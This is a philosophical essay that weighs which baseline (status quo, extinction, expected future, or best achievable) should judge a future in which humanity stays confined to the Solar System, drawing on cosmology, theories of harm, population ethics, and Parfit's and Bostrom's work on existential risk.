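# Is losing the cosmic endowment a loss? Choosing a baseline for judging humanity's future

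## The cosmic endowment and four possible baselines

A baseline is the state or prospect against which people compare an outcome when they call it a gain or a loss. How people judge humanity's long-run future depends heavily on which baseline they pick. The clearest test case is confinement, a future in which humanity survives and may flourish but never gets beyond the Solar System.

People who compare confinement with the world as it is will probably see it as an enormous improvement, because it offers a long and secure future with far more energy than anyone uses now. Those who compare it with what a spacefaring civilisation could reach see the loss of almost everything. An online essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, takes the gloomier view of a similar future, in which superintelligent AIs let humanity live well but leave it only a "tiny sliver" of the available resources.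 The title uses "baseline" differently, to mean the default outcome. The two groups could agree on every fact about life in such a future and still disagree about whether to regret it.

### How much there is to reach

The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use before cosmic expansion carries it too far away. It is finite because the expansion of space is speeding up. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculates its limit under ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model, in which a constant "dark energy" drives the acceleration. Light leaving Earth today would never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away, because the space between them expands too fast. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those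 in the observable universe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

Other estimates are lower. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives about 4 billion reachable galaxies, and Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an online reference entry, gives about 4×10²⁰ stars. Nobody knows how many small, faint galaxies there are, and Ord's 20 billion is a rounded figure based on one estimate of the density of galaxies in space. Travel speed matters more, because ships that average a tenth of the speed of light cover a tenth of the distance in every direction and reach only a thousandth of the matter, as volume grows with the cube of distance.

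We also may not be able to use all the matter we can reach. Ord points out that 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin plasma between the galaxies, and nobody has much idea how to exploit either. But stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, while matter that falls into a black hole can give up 5.7% of its mass as light, so an advanced enough civilisation might get far more energy from a star than it would emit as starlight. Other civilisations may also have claims on some of the territory. Estimates of the usable total could be off by orders of magnitude in either direction.

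The figure of 16.5 billion light-years also depends on unsettled physics. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM*, a 2025 review, describes evidence at more than three standard deviations that dark energy changes over time, based on measurements by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument combined with other data. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying, and in one model they get a 93.8% preference for a future transition that may end with the universe collapsing. That percentage applies only to that model, and physicists usually want more than three standard deviations before they announce a discovery. Ord sorts the alternatives by a parameter *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. ΛCDM has *w* = −1. If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, the picture stays roughly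 the same. Above −1/3, there is no finite limit on how many galaxies one could reach. Below −1, the expansion eventually rips apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

This matters less for judging confinement than one might think. The University of Arizona's *How Many Stars are in The Milky Way?* (2025) gives the usual estimate of about 100 billion stars in our galaxy. Gravity holds them together, so they stay within reach however dark energy behaves, unless the universe ends early. If humanity stays at one star, it gives up about 100 billion others even if every other galaxy turns out to be unreachable.

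On these figures, confinement is such a large loss because it is permanent. About three galaxies slip out of reach every year, which Ord calculates is only one part in 5 billion of the affectable volume. A civilisation that stayed at home for a million years and then set out would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and after 100 million years about 2%. It would take around 150 billion years for it to be cut off from everything except the 55 galaxies of the Local Group.

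### One star against the present and against the whole

Power, or energy per second, gives a common scale for comparing the present, confinement and the full endowment. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), world energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 trillion watts. The other figures below are Ord's, and the right-hand column is calculated by division.

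| Source of power | Watts | Multiple of humanity's use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 2025 | 1.9×10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 2×10¹⁷ | about 10,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4×10²⁶ | about 20 trillion |
| The Milky Way's stars | 4×10³⁷ | about 2×10²⁴ |
| The affectable universe's stars | 4×10⁴⁶ | about 2×10³³ |

A confined civilisation that captured all the Sun's light would have about 20 trillion times the power humanity uses now, but only one part in 10²⁰ (a hundred billion billion) of the starlight in the affectable universe. That share is negligible, though measured in orders of magnitude it is about two-fifths of the way from humanity's present power use to the full endowment.

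The comparison leaves out time and safety, so if anything it makes confinement look better than it is. The Sun has roughly five billion years of ordinary burning left, while the smallest red dwarf stars should last for trillions of years. And as Ord notes, a civilisation with independent settlements around many stars is much harder to wipe out than one with a single home.

### The four baselines

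The status-quo baseline is the present condition of the world, or its continuation. Confinement is much better than this baseline, provided the extra energy goes into lives worth living.

The extinction baseline assigns zero to humanity dying out now. By this standard, any future that contains more good than bad is a gain, including one in which humanity is confined. Statements like "1% of the best possible future" also need a fixed zero to mean anything. Adding a million to the value of every outcome leaves the differences between outcomes the same but changes the percentages.

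The expected-future baseline is the average value of all the futures now open, weighted by their probability. This baseline changes with the evidence. If engineers learned that interstellar travel was far harder than expected, the expected value of the future would drop, and confinement to the Solar System would look less like a loss even though nothing about life there had changed.

The best-achievable baseline is the best future that humanity could realistically bring about. No outcome can count as a gain against it, so it measures only shortfalls. The baseline depends on what counts as realistic. Ord's sphere marks what physics permits, but a civilisation whose ships never exceeded a tenth of light speed could reach much less. A future's value also depends on more than territory. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that most achievable value lies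 in a narrow range of feasible outcomes. If that is right, humanity could settle billions of galaxies and still realise only a small fraction of the value it could have achieved.

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys most of the value or potential of humanity's future. Whether confinement counts as one depends largely on which of these standards the definition uses.

### Three things "the present" can mean

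"Better than the present" sounds like the easiest of these comparisons. But people use "the present" for at least three different things.

It can mean today's quality of life, which covers how well people live now and perhaps how many of them there are. That is a level, so we should compare it with another level, such as the quality of life in a confined civilisation ten thousand years from now.

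The status-quo baseline can mean that today's world continues, with about the same population living about as well until the brightening Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. The value of that future adds up over a very long time, so it should be compared with the total value of another whole future. The baseline can also refer to quality of life, so anyone who uses it has to say which meaning they intend.

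Or it can mean humanity's current prospects, including the chances of ruin and success, which is the same as the expected-future baseline. Someone who says that confinement would leave humanity "worse off than now" may well mean this, but a listener thinking of living standards will find the remark absurd.

Comparing a single moment with a whole future is a category mistake, like comparing this month's salary with a lifetime's earnings. The comparison is useful only once both are expressed as the same kind of quantity.

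### A worked example

Here are four possible futures, with invented values and probabilities. In this example, "the present" means today's world continued, so every row describes a whole future.

| Future | Value | Chance | Against the status quo | Against the expected future | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | 0 | 10% | −1 | −100% | 0% |
| Today's world continued | 1 | 70% | 0 | −99.999% | 0.0001% |
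| Confinement | 1,000 | 10% | +999 | −99% | 0.1% |
| Settlement of the reachable universe | 1,000,000 | 10% | +999,999 | +899% | 100% |

The expected value is (0.1 × 0) + (0.7 × 1) + (0.1 × 1,000) + (0.1 × 1,000,000), or about 100,101. Confinement, with a value of 1,000, is a gain of 999 over the status quo and 1,000 over extinction, but a loss of about 99% relative to the expected future. It has a thousandth of the value of the best future.

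The one-in-ten chance of settlement accounts for 99.9% of the expected value, so there is a nine-in-ten chance that the future will be at least 99% worse than expected. The most likely outcome, in which today's world carries on, falls even further short than confinement does. Some readers will take this as a sign that the expected future is an odd baseline for measuring losses. Others will say it correctly reflects how much depends on a single possibility.

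It would also take a large change in the odds to reverse the verdict. Suppose the chances of extinction and of confinement stay at 10% each, and any probability taken from settlement goes to today's world continued. Confinement then becomes a gain relative to the expected future only if the chance of settlement falls below about 0.09%, or one in 1,100.

### Linear and bounded value

The example assumes that settlement is worth a thousand times as much as confinement. We can't derive that figure from astronomy, because it depends on how value grows with resources.

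On a linear view, twice the resources, used well, produce twice the value. On a bounded view, additional resources add less and less value, and total value has a ceiling. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an online essay on how demanding different moral views are about the future, also considers views on which value grows faster than resources and views on which it grows ever more slowly but without limit. It rates the first very implausible and the second less plausible than views with a ceiling. One example it gives of a view with no upper limit is risk-neutral total utilitarianism, on which enough happy people can add up to any amount of value.

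On a truly linear view, value is proportional to power, and the example becomes far more lopsided. If continuing today's world is worth 1, confinement is worth about 2×10¹³ and settlement about 2×10³³. Confinement then achieves one part in 10²⁰ of the value of the best future. It achieved one part in a thousand with the invented figures because extra resources lose most of their worth in that version.

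Suppose instead that value has a ceiling not far above what one star can provide, so that settlement is worth 1,500 and everything else stays the same. The expected value drops to about 251. Confinement is then worth four times the expected value and two-thirds of the best outcome, and it would be strange to call it a disaster on any of the four baselines.

A ceiling alone does not guarantee that result, though. Let *R* be the resources a civilisation uses well, counted in Suns, and let the share of the ceiling it achieves be *R*/(*R* + *K*), where *K* is the amount that gets it halfway. If *K* is a tenth of a Sun, a civilisation confined to the Solar System (*R* = 1) achieves 91% of the ceiling. People who believe in a ceiling because of ordinary intuitions about a good life have reason to set *K* about that low, since a happy, long-lived Solar System would already contain most of what they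 picture in a good world. But if *K* is a hundred billion Suns, about one Milky Way, the same civilisation achieves a hundred-billionth of the ceiling, and the bounded view is practically the same as the linear one for any civilisation much smaller than a galaxy.

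## Worse than before or worse than otherwise: how philosophers define a loss

The comparisons so far treat a future as a quantity of value, but people who call confinement a loss often mean that it leaves somebody worse off. Philosophers have long argued about what makes a person worse off, mostly in debates over the definition of harm, and most of their definitions need a baseline. The two main baselines are how the person was doing before and how she would have been doing otherwise.

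### Worse than before

On the temporal account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they were before. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, gives the example of a cat that scratches its owner, whose arm was fine before and is now sore. By this test, confinement to the Solar System harms nobody as long as life there goes at least as well as it does today, since humanity has no other stars to lose. Confinement would be a forgone gain, a benefit that people could have had but did not get. People tend to mind a forgone gain less than an equal loss, which is close to what psychologists call loss aversion, but whether they should is a separate question.

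The temporal account can count an act as harmful because things got worse after it, even if the act didn't make them worse. In one of Immerman's cases, a doctor treats a patient with a progressive disease, and she keeps declining, but more slowly than she would have without the treatment. The temporal account implies that the doctor harmed her, because she is worse off than before, even though he clearly helped her. Immerman points out that medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. He concludes that a good baseline should hold outside factors constant.

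The temporal account also has trouble with people who stay the same when they were about to improve. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, discusses a patient who is about to recover when a doctor gives her a drug that delays her recovery. She is no worse off than she was an hour ago, yet the drug has surely harmed her. Unruh, who defends a version of the temporal account, replies that the patient is still worse off than she was before she fell ill, and that the drug keeps her that way for longer. Unruh uses the account only to identify who suffers harm, and thinks that facts about what would have happened otherwise may help to determine who is responsible for it.

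But this reply works only because the patient used to be healthy, whereas humanity has never lived among the stars. Unruh admits that a purely temporal account has a similar gap, since it implies that someone born with a painful condition suffers no harm because they have never been better off.

The temporal account can yield a loss if prospects are part of how well off someone is. Unruh mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson that the patient is worse off as soon as she takes the drug, because her prospects of recovery are now worse. On the same reasoning, humanity would lose something on the day it became impossible to reach the stars, even if nobody's daily life changed. This view is close to the expected-future baseline. It also implies that a chance of something happening in a thousand years is part of how well off people are now, which many will doubt.

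### Worse than otherwise

The counterfactual comparative account compares how someone is now with how she would otherwise have been, rather than with how she was before. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) defines an event as harmful overall for someone if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur than she is as a result of it. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the closest one differs least from what actually happened. If the cat would otherwise have watched birds through the window, its owner's arm would have been uninjured, so the scratch was a harm. The account also gives sensible answers about the two patients. The treatment helped, because the decline would have been faster without it, and the drug that delayed recovery did harm.

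To apply this to confinement, we have to name an event. Suppose a future world government permanently bans travel to other stars. We can treat humanity as a single person for now and use the invented values from the earlier example. If people would otherwise have settled the reachable universe, the ban leaves them 999,000 worse off. If their colonies would have fought a war that killed everyone, it leaves them 1,000 better off. Unlike the expected-future baseline, this comparison counts only the one outcome that would have happened without the ban, which nobody will ever observe.

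One objection to the counterfactual account comes from preemption, where a bad event prevents a worse one. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, discusses a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes someone who has annoyed him. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have done something even more violent. His victim is better off than in the closest possible world without the choking, so on the counterfactual account the choking is a benefit. Both philosophers find this preposterous. Similarly, if a rival faction would have destroyed every launch site had the ban failed, then the ban left humanity no worse off and harmed nobody, even though it keeps everyone at home.

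The other main objection is that too many things would count as harms. In a case that Unruh takes from Duncan Purves, Batman intends to give Robin some golf clubs, but tries them out and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman hadn't tried the clubs, so on this view Batman harmed him by trying them, which few people believe. By the same reasoning, a parliament that delays a starship programme by a year might harm humanity by depriving it of the three or so galaxies that move out of reach in that time.

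These disputes are still open. Hanna defended the account against both objections, but de Villiers-Botha (2017) argued in *Harm* that the defence fails. Klocksiem (2022) returned to the golf clubs example in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, and *Doing Harm*, a 2023 reply, raises three sets of problems for his solution. Immerman notes that preemption has led some philosophers to suggest dropping the concept of harm from moral theory.

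Immerman's own solution is to compare an act with doing nothing to the person. If Knight had done nothing to his victim, the victim would have been fine, so the choking was a harm. If you need help moving house and a neighbour doesn't come, he hasn't harmed you, because he has done nothing to you. On this account, it matters how confinement comes about. A government that forcibly stops people with working ships from leaving harms them, because they would have been better off if it had done nothing to them. A civilisation that never builds ships has only failed to benefit its descendants, however much they miss.

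Norcross has a case that makes doing nothing seem a poor baseline. An agent faces a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If she presses none, a victim will suffer excruciating pain. Button 99 makes the pain slightly milder, 98 slightly milder still, and so on down to 0, which spares him entirely. She presses 99. Compared with doing nothing, she has benefited him, though she could have prevented all his pain just as easily. Eggleston accepts that it was a benefit and adds that this doesn't excuse her. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, answers that calling it a benefit then makes no difference to how we should judge her choice, because we already know everything relevant once we have ranked the buttons.

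For Norcross, the baseline depends on the conversation. On his account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and which alternative is appropriate depends partly on what the speakers have in mind. In his example, his father writes a will that leaves him half an estate. Without a will he would have received all of it, but he has been a bad son and deserves none. It can be true that the will harmed him when the conversation is about his plans to invest the whole estate, and that it benefited him when the conversation is about how he treated his father. Similarly, people can truthfully call confinement a harm to humanity when they are discussing the settlement of galaxies and a benefit when they are discussing extinction.

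Eggleston finds this strange, because a person could then say, with no new information, that she spoke truly yesterday when she called an act a harming, but that it was not a harming. Norcross replies that other words work like this. A politician who tells two audiences that her proposal is popular may be right in one hall and wrong in the next. He also thinks such shifts are rare, since people discussing button 99 would almost always compare it with button 0, which is just as easy to press and carries no extra risk. The same reasoning doesn't apply to confinement, because settling even our own galaxy would take at least tens of thousands of years and might bring dangers of its own, which makes it a less obvious comparison than button 0.

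Other philosophers want to change how a definition of loss uses alternatives. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that a situation raises particular questions about what is good for someone, and that only some of the available acts bear directly on them. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, prefers a contrastive theory that avoids the difficulty of specifying the appropriate alternative. The contrastive approach seems the most useful for confinement, because confinement can be both worse than settlement and better than extinction, and each comparison makes its baseline explicit.

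### Badly off, without a comparison

Some philosophers, including Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman, defend non-comparative accounts of harm. On these accounts, people suffer harm when they are badly off, regardless of how well off they were before or would otherwise have been. Unruh quotes Shiffrin's complaint that comparative accounts treat a billionaire's accidental loss of a thousand dollars as a harm. On a non-comparative account, the person born with a painful condition suffers harm, as most of us would expect, but the inhabitants of a flourishing Solar System do not, because they are not badly off.

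The difficulty is that people can lose something and still be doing well. Unruh gives the example of a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She remains very intelligent but seems to have suffered harm. Unruh therefore proposes a hybrid account, on which a person suffers harm if she is in a bad state or if her well-being is lower than before. People in a flourishing confinement meet neither condition.

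In the closest parallel to confinement in Unruh's paper, Ann prevents Bob from buying a lottery ticket that would have won. Bob is neither badly off nor worse off than before, so on the hybrid account he suffers no harm, though he has missed a large benefit. Unruh still thinks there is something objectionable about what Ann did, because preventing a benefit is worse than failing to provide one.

That objection is weaker in another version of the story. Bob regularly wastes money on lotteries, and Ann, who knows how poor the odds are, persuades him to put the money into his pension instead. The ticket would have won, so Bob misses the same fortune. A civilisation that turns down a dangerous programme of expansion for a secure life at home looks more like Bob in this version. If its rulers forcibly stop it from leaving, it looks more like Bob in the earlier version, where Ann keeps him from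 buying the ticket.

### What is normal and what is owed

Whether Ann wronged Bob may depend on what he had a right to. The philosopher Robert Nozick considered such rights in his 1969 article "Coercion", where he tried to distinguish threats from offers. Roughly, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Both definitions need a baseline. Nozick used the normal and expected course of events. Kiener explains in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that this baseline can be statistical (what usually happens) or moral (what ought to happen).

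In an example from Nozick, what usually happens differs from what morality requires. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he promises to skip the next day's beating if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should beat the slave or hold him as a slave at all. Nozick uses whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer to be free and not beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

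The rule can also make what usually happens the baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts Nozick's case of a drug supplier who tells an addict that he can have his usual $20 dose only if he also performs a disagreeable task. Morality may require the supplier to sell no drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so he too faces a threat.

Critics have attacked the weight Nozick gave to preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue, though questions about wrongdoing and responsibility require a moral baseline.

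Nozick's rule sets the baseline at either what people normally expect or what morality requires, so even on this rule, wanting the galaxy would not be enough to make it part of the baseline. Confinement to the Solar System is no loss on the statistical baseline, because humans have always lived there. Any complaint therefore has to rest on the moral baseline, and on whether anyone is entitled to the galaxy.

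An entitlement could be a right to travel to the stars without interference, or a much stronger right to receive the stars or the means of reaching them. International law offers something like the weaker right. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space free for all states to explore and use, and forbids them to claim any of it as territory. If people have a moral right of that kind, a ban on departure puts them below the moral baseline, but merely failing to leave does not, because nobody has denied them anything.

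The case is harder if someone could easily take humanity to the stars but refuses. The same Stanford notes raise the question with a drowning person. Throwing her overboard would violate her rights, but refusing an easy rescue might not. If it doesn't, a passer-by could demand an exorbitant payment for saving her without making a threat. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, adds that some people would object to a moral baseline that includes only prior rights and would also count the total good an act produces. On that baseline, the value of settlement might create a duty to pursue it, and confinement would then fall short of what morality requires even though nobody ever owned the stars.

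Defining harm by what morality requires can miss justified harms, though. In another of Immerman's cases, a parent throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack her toddler. She has a duty to throw it, so the dog is no worse off than if she had done her duty, but she clearly harms the dog. Similarly, a government might be right to keep humanity at home to prevent a catastrophe and still harm the people it stops from leaving.

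### Who loses?

The discussion so far has treated the loss as humanity's. But much of what would be lost through confinement is the lives of people who would have been born around other stars. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so people who are never born can't be victims of confinement. People alive today probably lose little, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that they could gain a great deal from settlement if they lived long enough to see it.

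The inhabitants of the confined civilisation are not victims either. Who is born depends on who has children together and when, and a decision as large as whether to settle the galaxy would change both for almost everyone. After enough generations, the two futures would have no people in common. Someone living in the confined future couldn't complain that settlement would have been better for her, because she would never have existed if it had happened.

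The philosopher Derek Parfit made this puzzle famous as the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* presents it as a conflict between intuitions. We tend to think that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person, and that an act doesn't make things worse for someone if it gives her a flawed but worthwhile life and she could not otherwise have existed. Yet some acts of that kind seem wrong. For example, a reckless environmental policy may leave later generations much worse off than the people who would have lived under a responsible one. But the policy also changes who is born, so the people who live with its effects would not have existed without it.

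The counterfactual account has the same problem, because it compares how each person fares with how that same person would otherwise have fared. A non-comparative account avoids part of the problem. On that account, people confined to the Solar System would be harmed if they lived in misery, whoever they were and whatever the alternative, but no one would be harmed if they flourished.

Many people also believe in an asymmetry between happy and miserable lives. They think it would be wrong to create a child who is certain to suffer terribly all her life, but that a couple who decide against having a happy child do nothing wrong. A person-affecting view easily explains why the couple are blameless, since the happy child would exist only if they had her, and without her there is no one to miss anything. But the miserable child would also exist only if someone created her. Defenders of the asymmetry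 have to explain why her possible suffering is a reason against creating her when the other child's possible happiness is no reason in favour.

On a strict version of the asymmetry, confinement can be better than settlement. Suppose settlement would add a trillion lives, 99% of them happy and the rest miserable. The 10 billion miserable lives count against settlement, while the 990 billion happy ones have no weight. On weaker versions, the happy lives can offset the miserable ones but still give no positive reason to settle.

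Totalists deny that a loss needs a victim. On their view, the value of a future is the sum of the well-being in all its lives, whoever lives them. The future is therefore worse if a happy life never happens, though not worse for anybody. In the environmental case, a totalist can prefer the responsible policy without asking whether the same people would exist either way. Parfit concluded that the theory he was looking for, which he named Theory X, "will not take a person-affecting form".

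Totalism leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If 10 billion people lived in the Solar System with excellent lives worth 100 units each, the total would be a trillion units. Two trillion settlers across the galaxy, with lives barely worth living at one unit each, would add up to twice as much. A totalist has to prefer the settled galaxy and regard confinement to the Solar System as a loss of half the possible value, even though the average life under confinement would be a hundred times better.

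Parfit (2017) widened the person-affecting approach in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, published after his death. On this wider view, we can benefit people by causing them to exist, even if never existing would not have been worse for them. He gave weight both to the total benefit and to how much each person benefits. The settlers who never exist are still not victims on this view, but the benefits they would have received count in favour of settlement.

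### Regret without a victim

We can regret confinement without counting the people it would prevent from existing. A half-built cathedral is a pity even if the town already has a good church, and some people feel the same about leaving human exploration unfinished. Knowledge may also matter apart from its effect on anyone's welfare. If confinement ruled out even robotic probes, a civilisation could still study distant galaxies through telescopes, but it could not sample the soil of a planet around another star or examine any life there.

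We can regret leaving a project unfinished only if someone has begun it. Such regret makes more sense for a civilisation that called back its first starships than for one that never tried to leave, unless we count the whole history of exploration as a single project that confinement cuts short.

The value of knowledge also doesn't seem to grow in proportion to territory. Biologists would learn an enormous amount from the first living planet that explorers reached, but probably very little from the billionth. If so, a civilisation that visited only the nearest few thousand stars might avoid most of this regret, although a totalist would say it had still lost almost everything.

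## How Parfit and Bostrom came to measure the future against its potential, 1984–2013

A totalist can regret that possible people will never live, even if nobody will ever miss them. That idea reached the study of human extinction largely through a short passage at the end of Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, in which he asks readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

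If we count only the dead, most people are right. About 4.8 billion people were alive in 1984, so the smaller war would have killed roughly 4.75 billion and the larger one only 48 million more. But Parfit was thinking about everyone who might live afterwards. Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second.

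Parfit thought that two different groups should agree with him. Classical utilitarians would see extinction as a vast reduction in the happiness there could have been. Others care more about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", such as the sciences, the arts and moral progress, and the greatest achievements in these may still lie ahead. For both groups, the argument depends on the survivors of the smaller war recovering. If they dwindled and died out within a few generations, the two wars would have much the same outcome. Parfit's claim about what most people believe was a guess, which psychologists have since tested.

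Parfit's argument does not depend on space travel. The billion years he refers to are years in which Earth stays habitable, so people who never left Earth could still have almost everything he feared losing. To conclude that confinement to Earth would be a catastrophe, one must also count the resources beyond Earth as part of humanity's future and put some futures in which people survive in the same category as extinction. Nick Bostrom took both steps within a two-year period.

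### Catastrophes that people survive

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they threaten (personal, local or global) and how severely (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk. Genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal.

An outcome can be terminal without killing anyone. For a single person, Bostrom's examples include severe brain damage and a life sentence in prison, because either would radically reduce someone's potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. Confinement to the Solar System might resemble a life sentence for humanity, except that prisoners usually want to get out and the people living there might be content to stay. If aspirations are the standard, we can't tell whether confinement is terminal until we know what those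 people want.

Under the formal definition, which has no such condition, an existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or else to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom divided these outcomes into four kinds. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, humanity survives but never develops into posthumanity, a society of technologically far more advanced beings. In a shriek, humanity reaches posthumanity but realises only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation drifts irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared or exist only to a "minuscule degree" of what it could have achieved.

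Happy confinement doesn't fit a single category on this list, because none of the four definitions mentions territory. If the inhabitants stay much like us, it is a crunch. If they become posthuman but use only one star out of billions, it looks more like a shriek or a whimper. Either way, it counts as an existential disaster, however pleasant life there is.

In the same paper, Bostrom called the world wars, the Black Death and other historical disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, since they did not settle the species' long-term fate. Critics have quoted the remark ever since. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, finds it callous and argues that genocide should count as existential even on Bostrom's own definition, because the perpetrators are trying to permanently remake the human condition by removing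 some ways of being human.

That argument works only if the attempt succeeds permanently and drastically reduces the potential of everyone who remains, which would be hard to show for any genocide so far. But the chapter has a point about scale, because nearly every past event, whether a disaster or an advance such as the eradication of smallpox, looks small when measured against all of humanity's possible future.

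### The cost of delay

A year later, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the size of that potential. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated people alive at once. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second of delay.

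For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom supposed that an average star could support 10 billion biological humans. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at once, and each second of delay would forgo more than 10¹³ lives. On Ord's figures, the affectable universe has between a hundred million and ten billion times as many stars as the supercluster.

Bostrom calls this forgone gain an opportunity cost, the economist's term for the value of an option someone gives up. He argues that safety matters far more than faster technological progress, though he first acknowledges that the figures seem to make faster progress more valuable than almost anything else a person could do.

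Suppose humanity has a probability *p* of becoming a settled civilisation, which would last *T* years and produce the same value every year. A delay of *D* years then loses *pD* years' worth of value in expectation, while an extra percentage point of probability gains 0.01*T* years' worth. The two balance when *D* = 0.01*T*/*p*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so let *T* be one billion. If success is almost certain, one more percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years. If the chance is only one half, it is worth 20 million.

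Bostrom estimates that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by "over 10 million years". Ord's calculation that galaxies slip out of reach slowly also suggests that delay matters much less than existential risk. Nobody today could plausibly delay settlement by more than decades or centuries, so Bostrom concludes that standard utilitarians should put all their effort into reducing existential risk.

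He thinks the conclusion also holds for many people who aren't utilitarians. They may value noble character or beauty as well as happiness, as long as they don't count one person's welfare for less because many others are already happy, and don't heavily discount the future. These conditions need to hold for only a significant part of what they value. Someone who prizes diversity, to which each additional billion people may add less than the last, can still accept the argument if they also care about the number of good lives. But the argument fails on a view that puts a low ceiling on total value.

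For Parfit, the great difference was between humanity's survival and its extinction. On Bostrom's argument, the difference between extinction and confinement to one star is tiny compared with the difference between confinement and settling a supercluster. His biological estimate is that a humanity confined to one star would have 10 billion people at a time, and a settled supercluster ten trillion times as many.

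The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström fears what leaders might do with arithmetic like this. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Is existential risk a useless category?*, he imagines the head of the CIA telling the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who took Bostrom literally might decide to destroy Germany with nuclear weapons. Häggström suggests that such an attack would raise the risk of a global nuclear war by more than one in a million, but he doubts that leaders would grasp this. He concludes that some acts are wrong no matter how much future value is at stake.

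This case remains troubling even if humanity never leaves Earth. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for a billion years, each for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ lives. A millionth of that is 10 billion, over a hundred times the population of Germany, so anyone who accepts Parfit's Earth-bound future and simply maximises expected lives has the same problem. One participant in the thread similarly argues that people who judge acts only by their consequences face such trades even when far less is at stake, as with the bombing of Hiroshima.

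Bostrom also considers the person-affecting view. On this view, if nobody alive today will live to use the stars, they lose nothing through confinement, but extinction would deprive them of the rest of their lives, which he puts at about 40 years for each of 6 billion people. He compares this loss with world poverty, hunger and disease, and says that reducing existential risk would then be very important but not completely dominant.

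But he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of a life-extension breakthrough within our lifetimes below about 1%. If some people alive now could enjoy billions of subjective years among the stars, even that small chance might be worth an enormous amount to them. They would also have reason to want technology to arrive quickly, because a safe future that begins after their deaths does them no good. A total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, whereas a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against that of dying in a catastrophe.

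This gives living people a strong reason to want longer lives, but less reason to want other stars. If 8 billion people shared the Sun's whole output, each would have about 5×10¹⁶ watts, a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Being confined to the solar system would be a serious loss to them only if having more than this would still make them much better off. Bostrom admits that the benefit of extra wealth falls off quickly today, and that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of far more modest means. But he argues that advanced technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and longer subjective lives without diminishing returns.

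### Technological maturity as the yardstick

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom replaced bangs and whimpers with four classes based on technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. The right-hand column below applies his classes to confinement.

| Class | What happens | Form of confinement it would include |
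|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | None |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | People never develop the means to leave |
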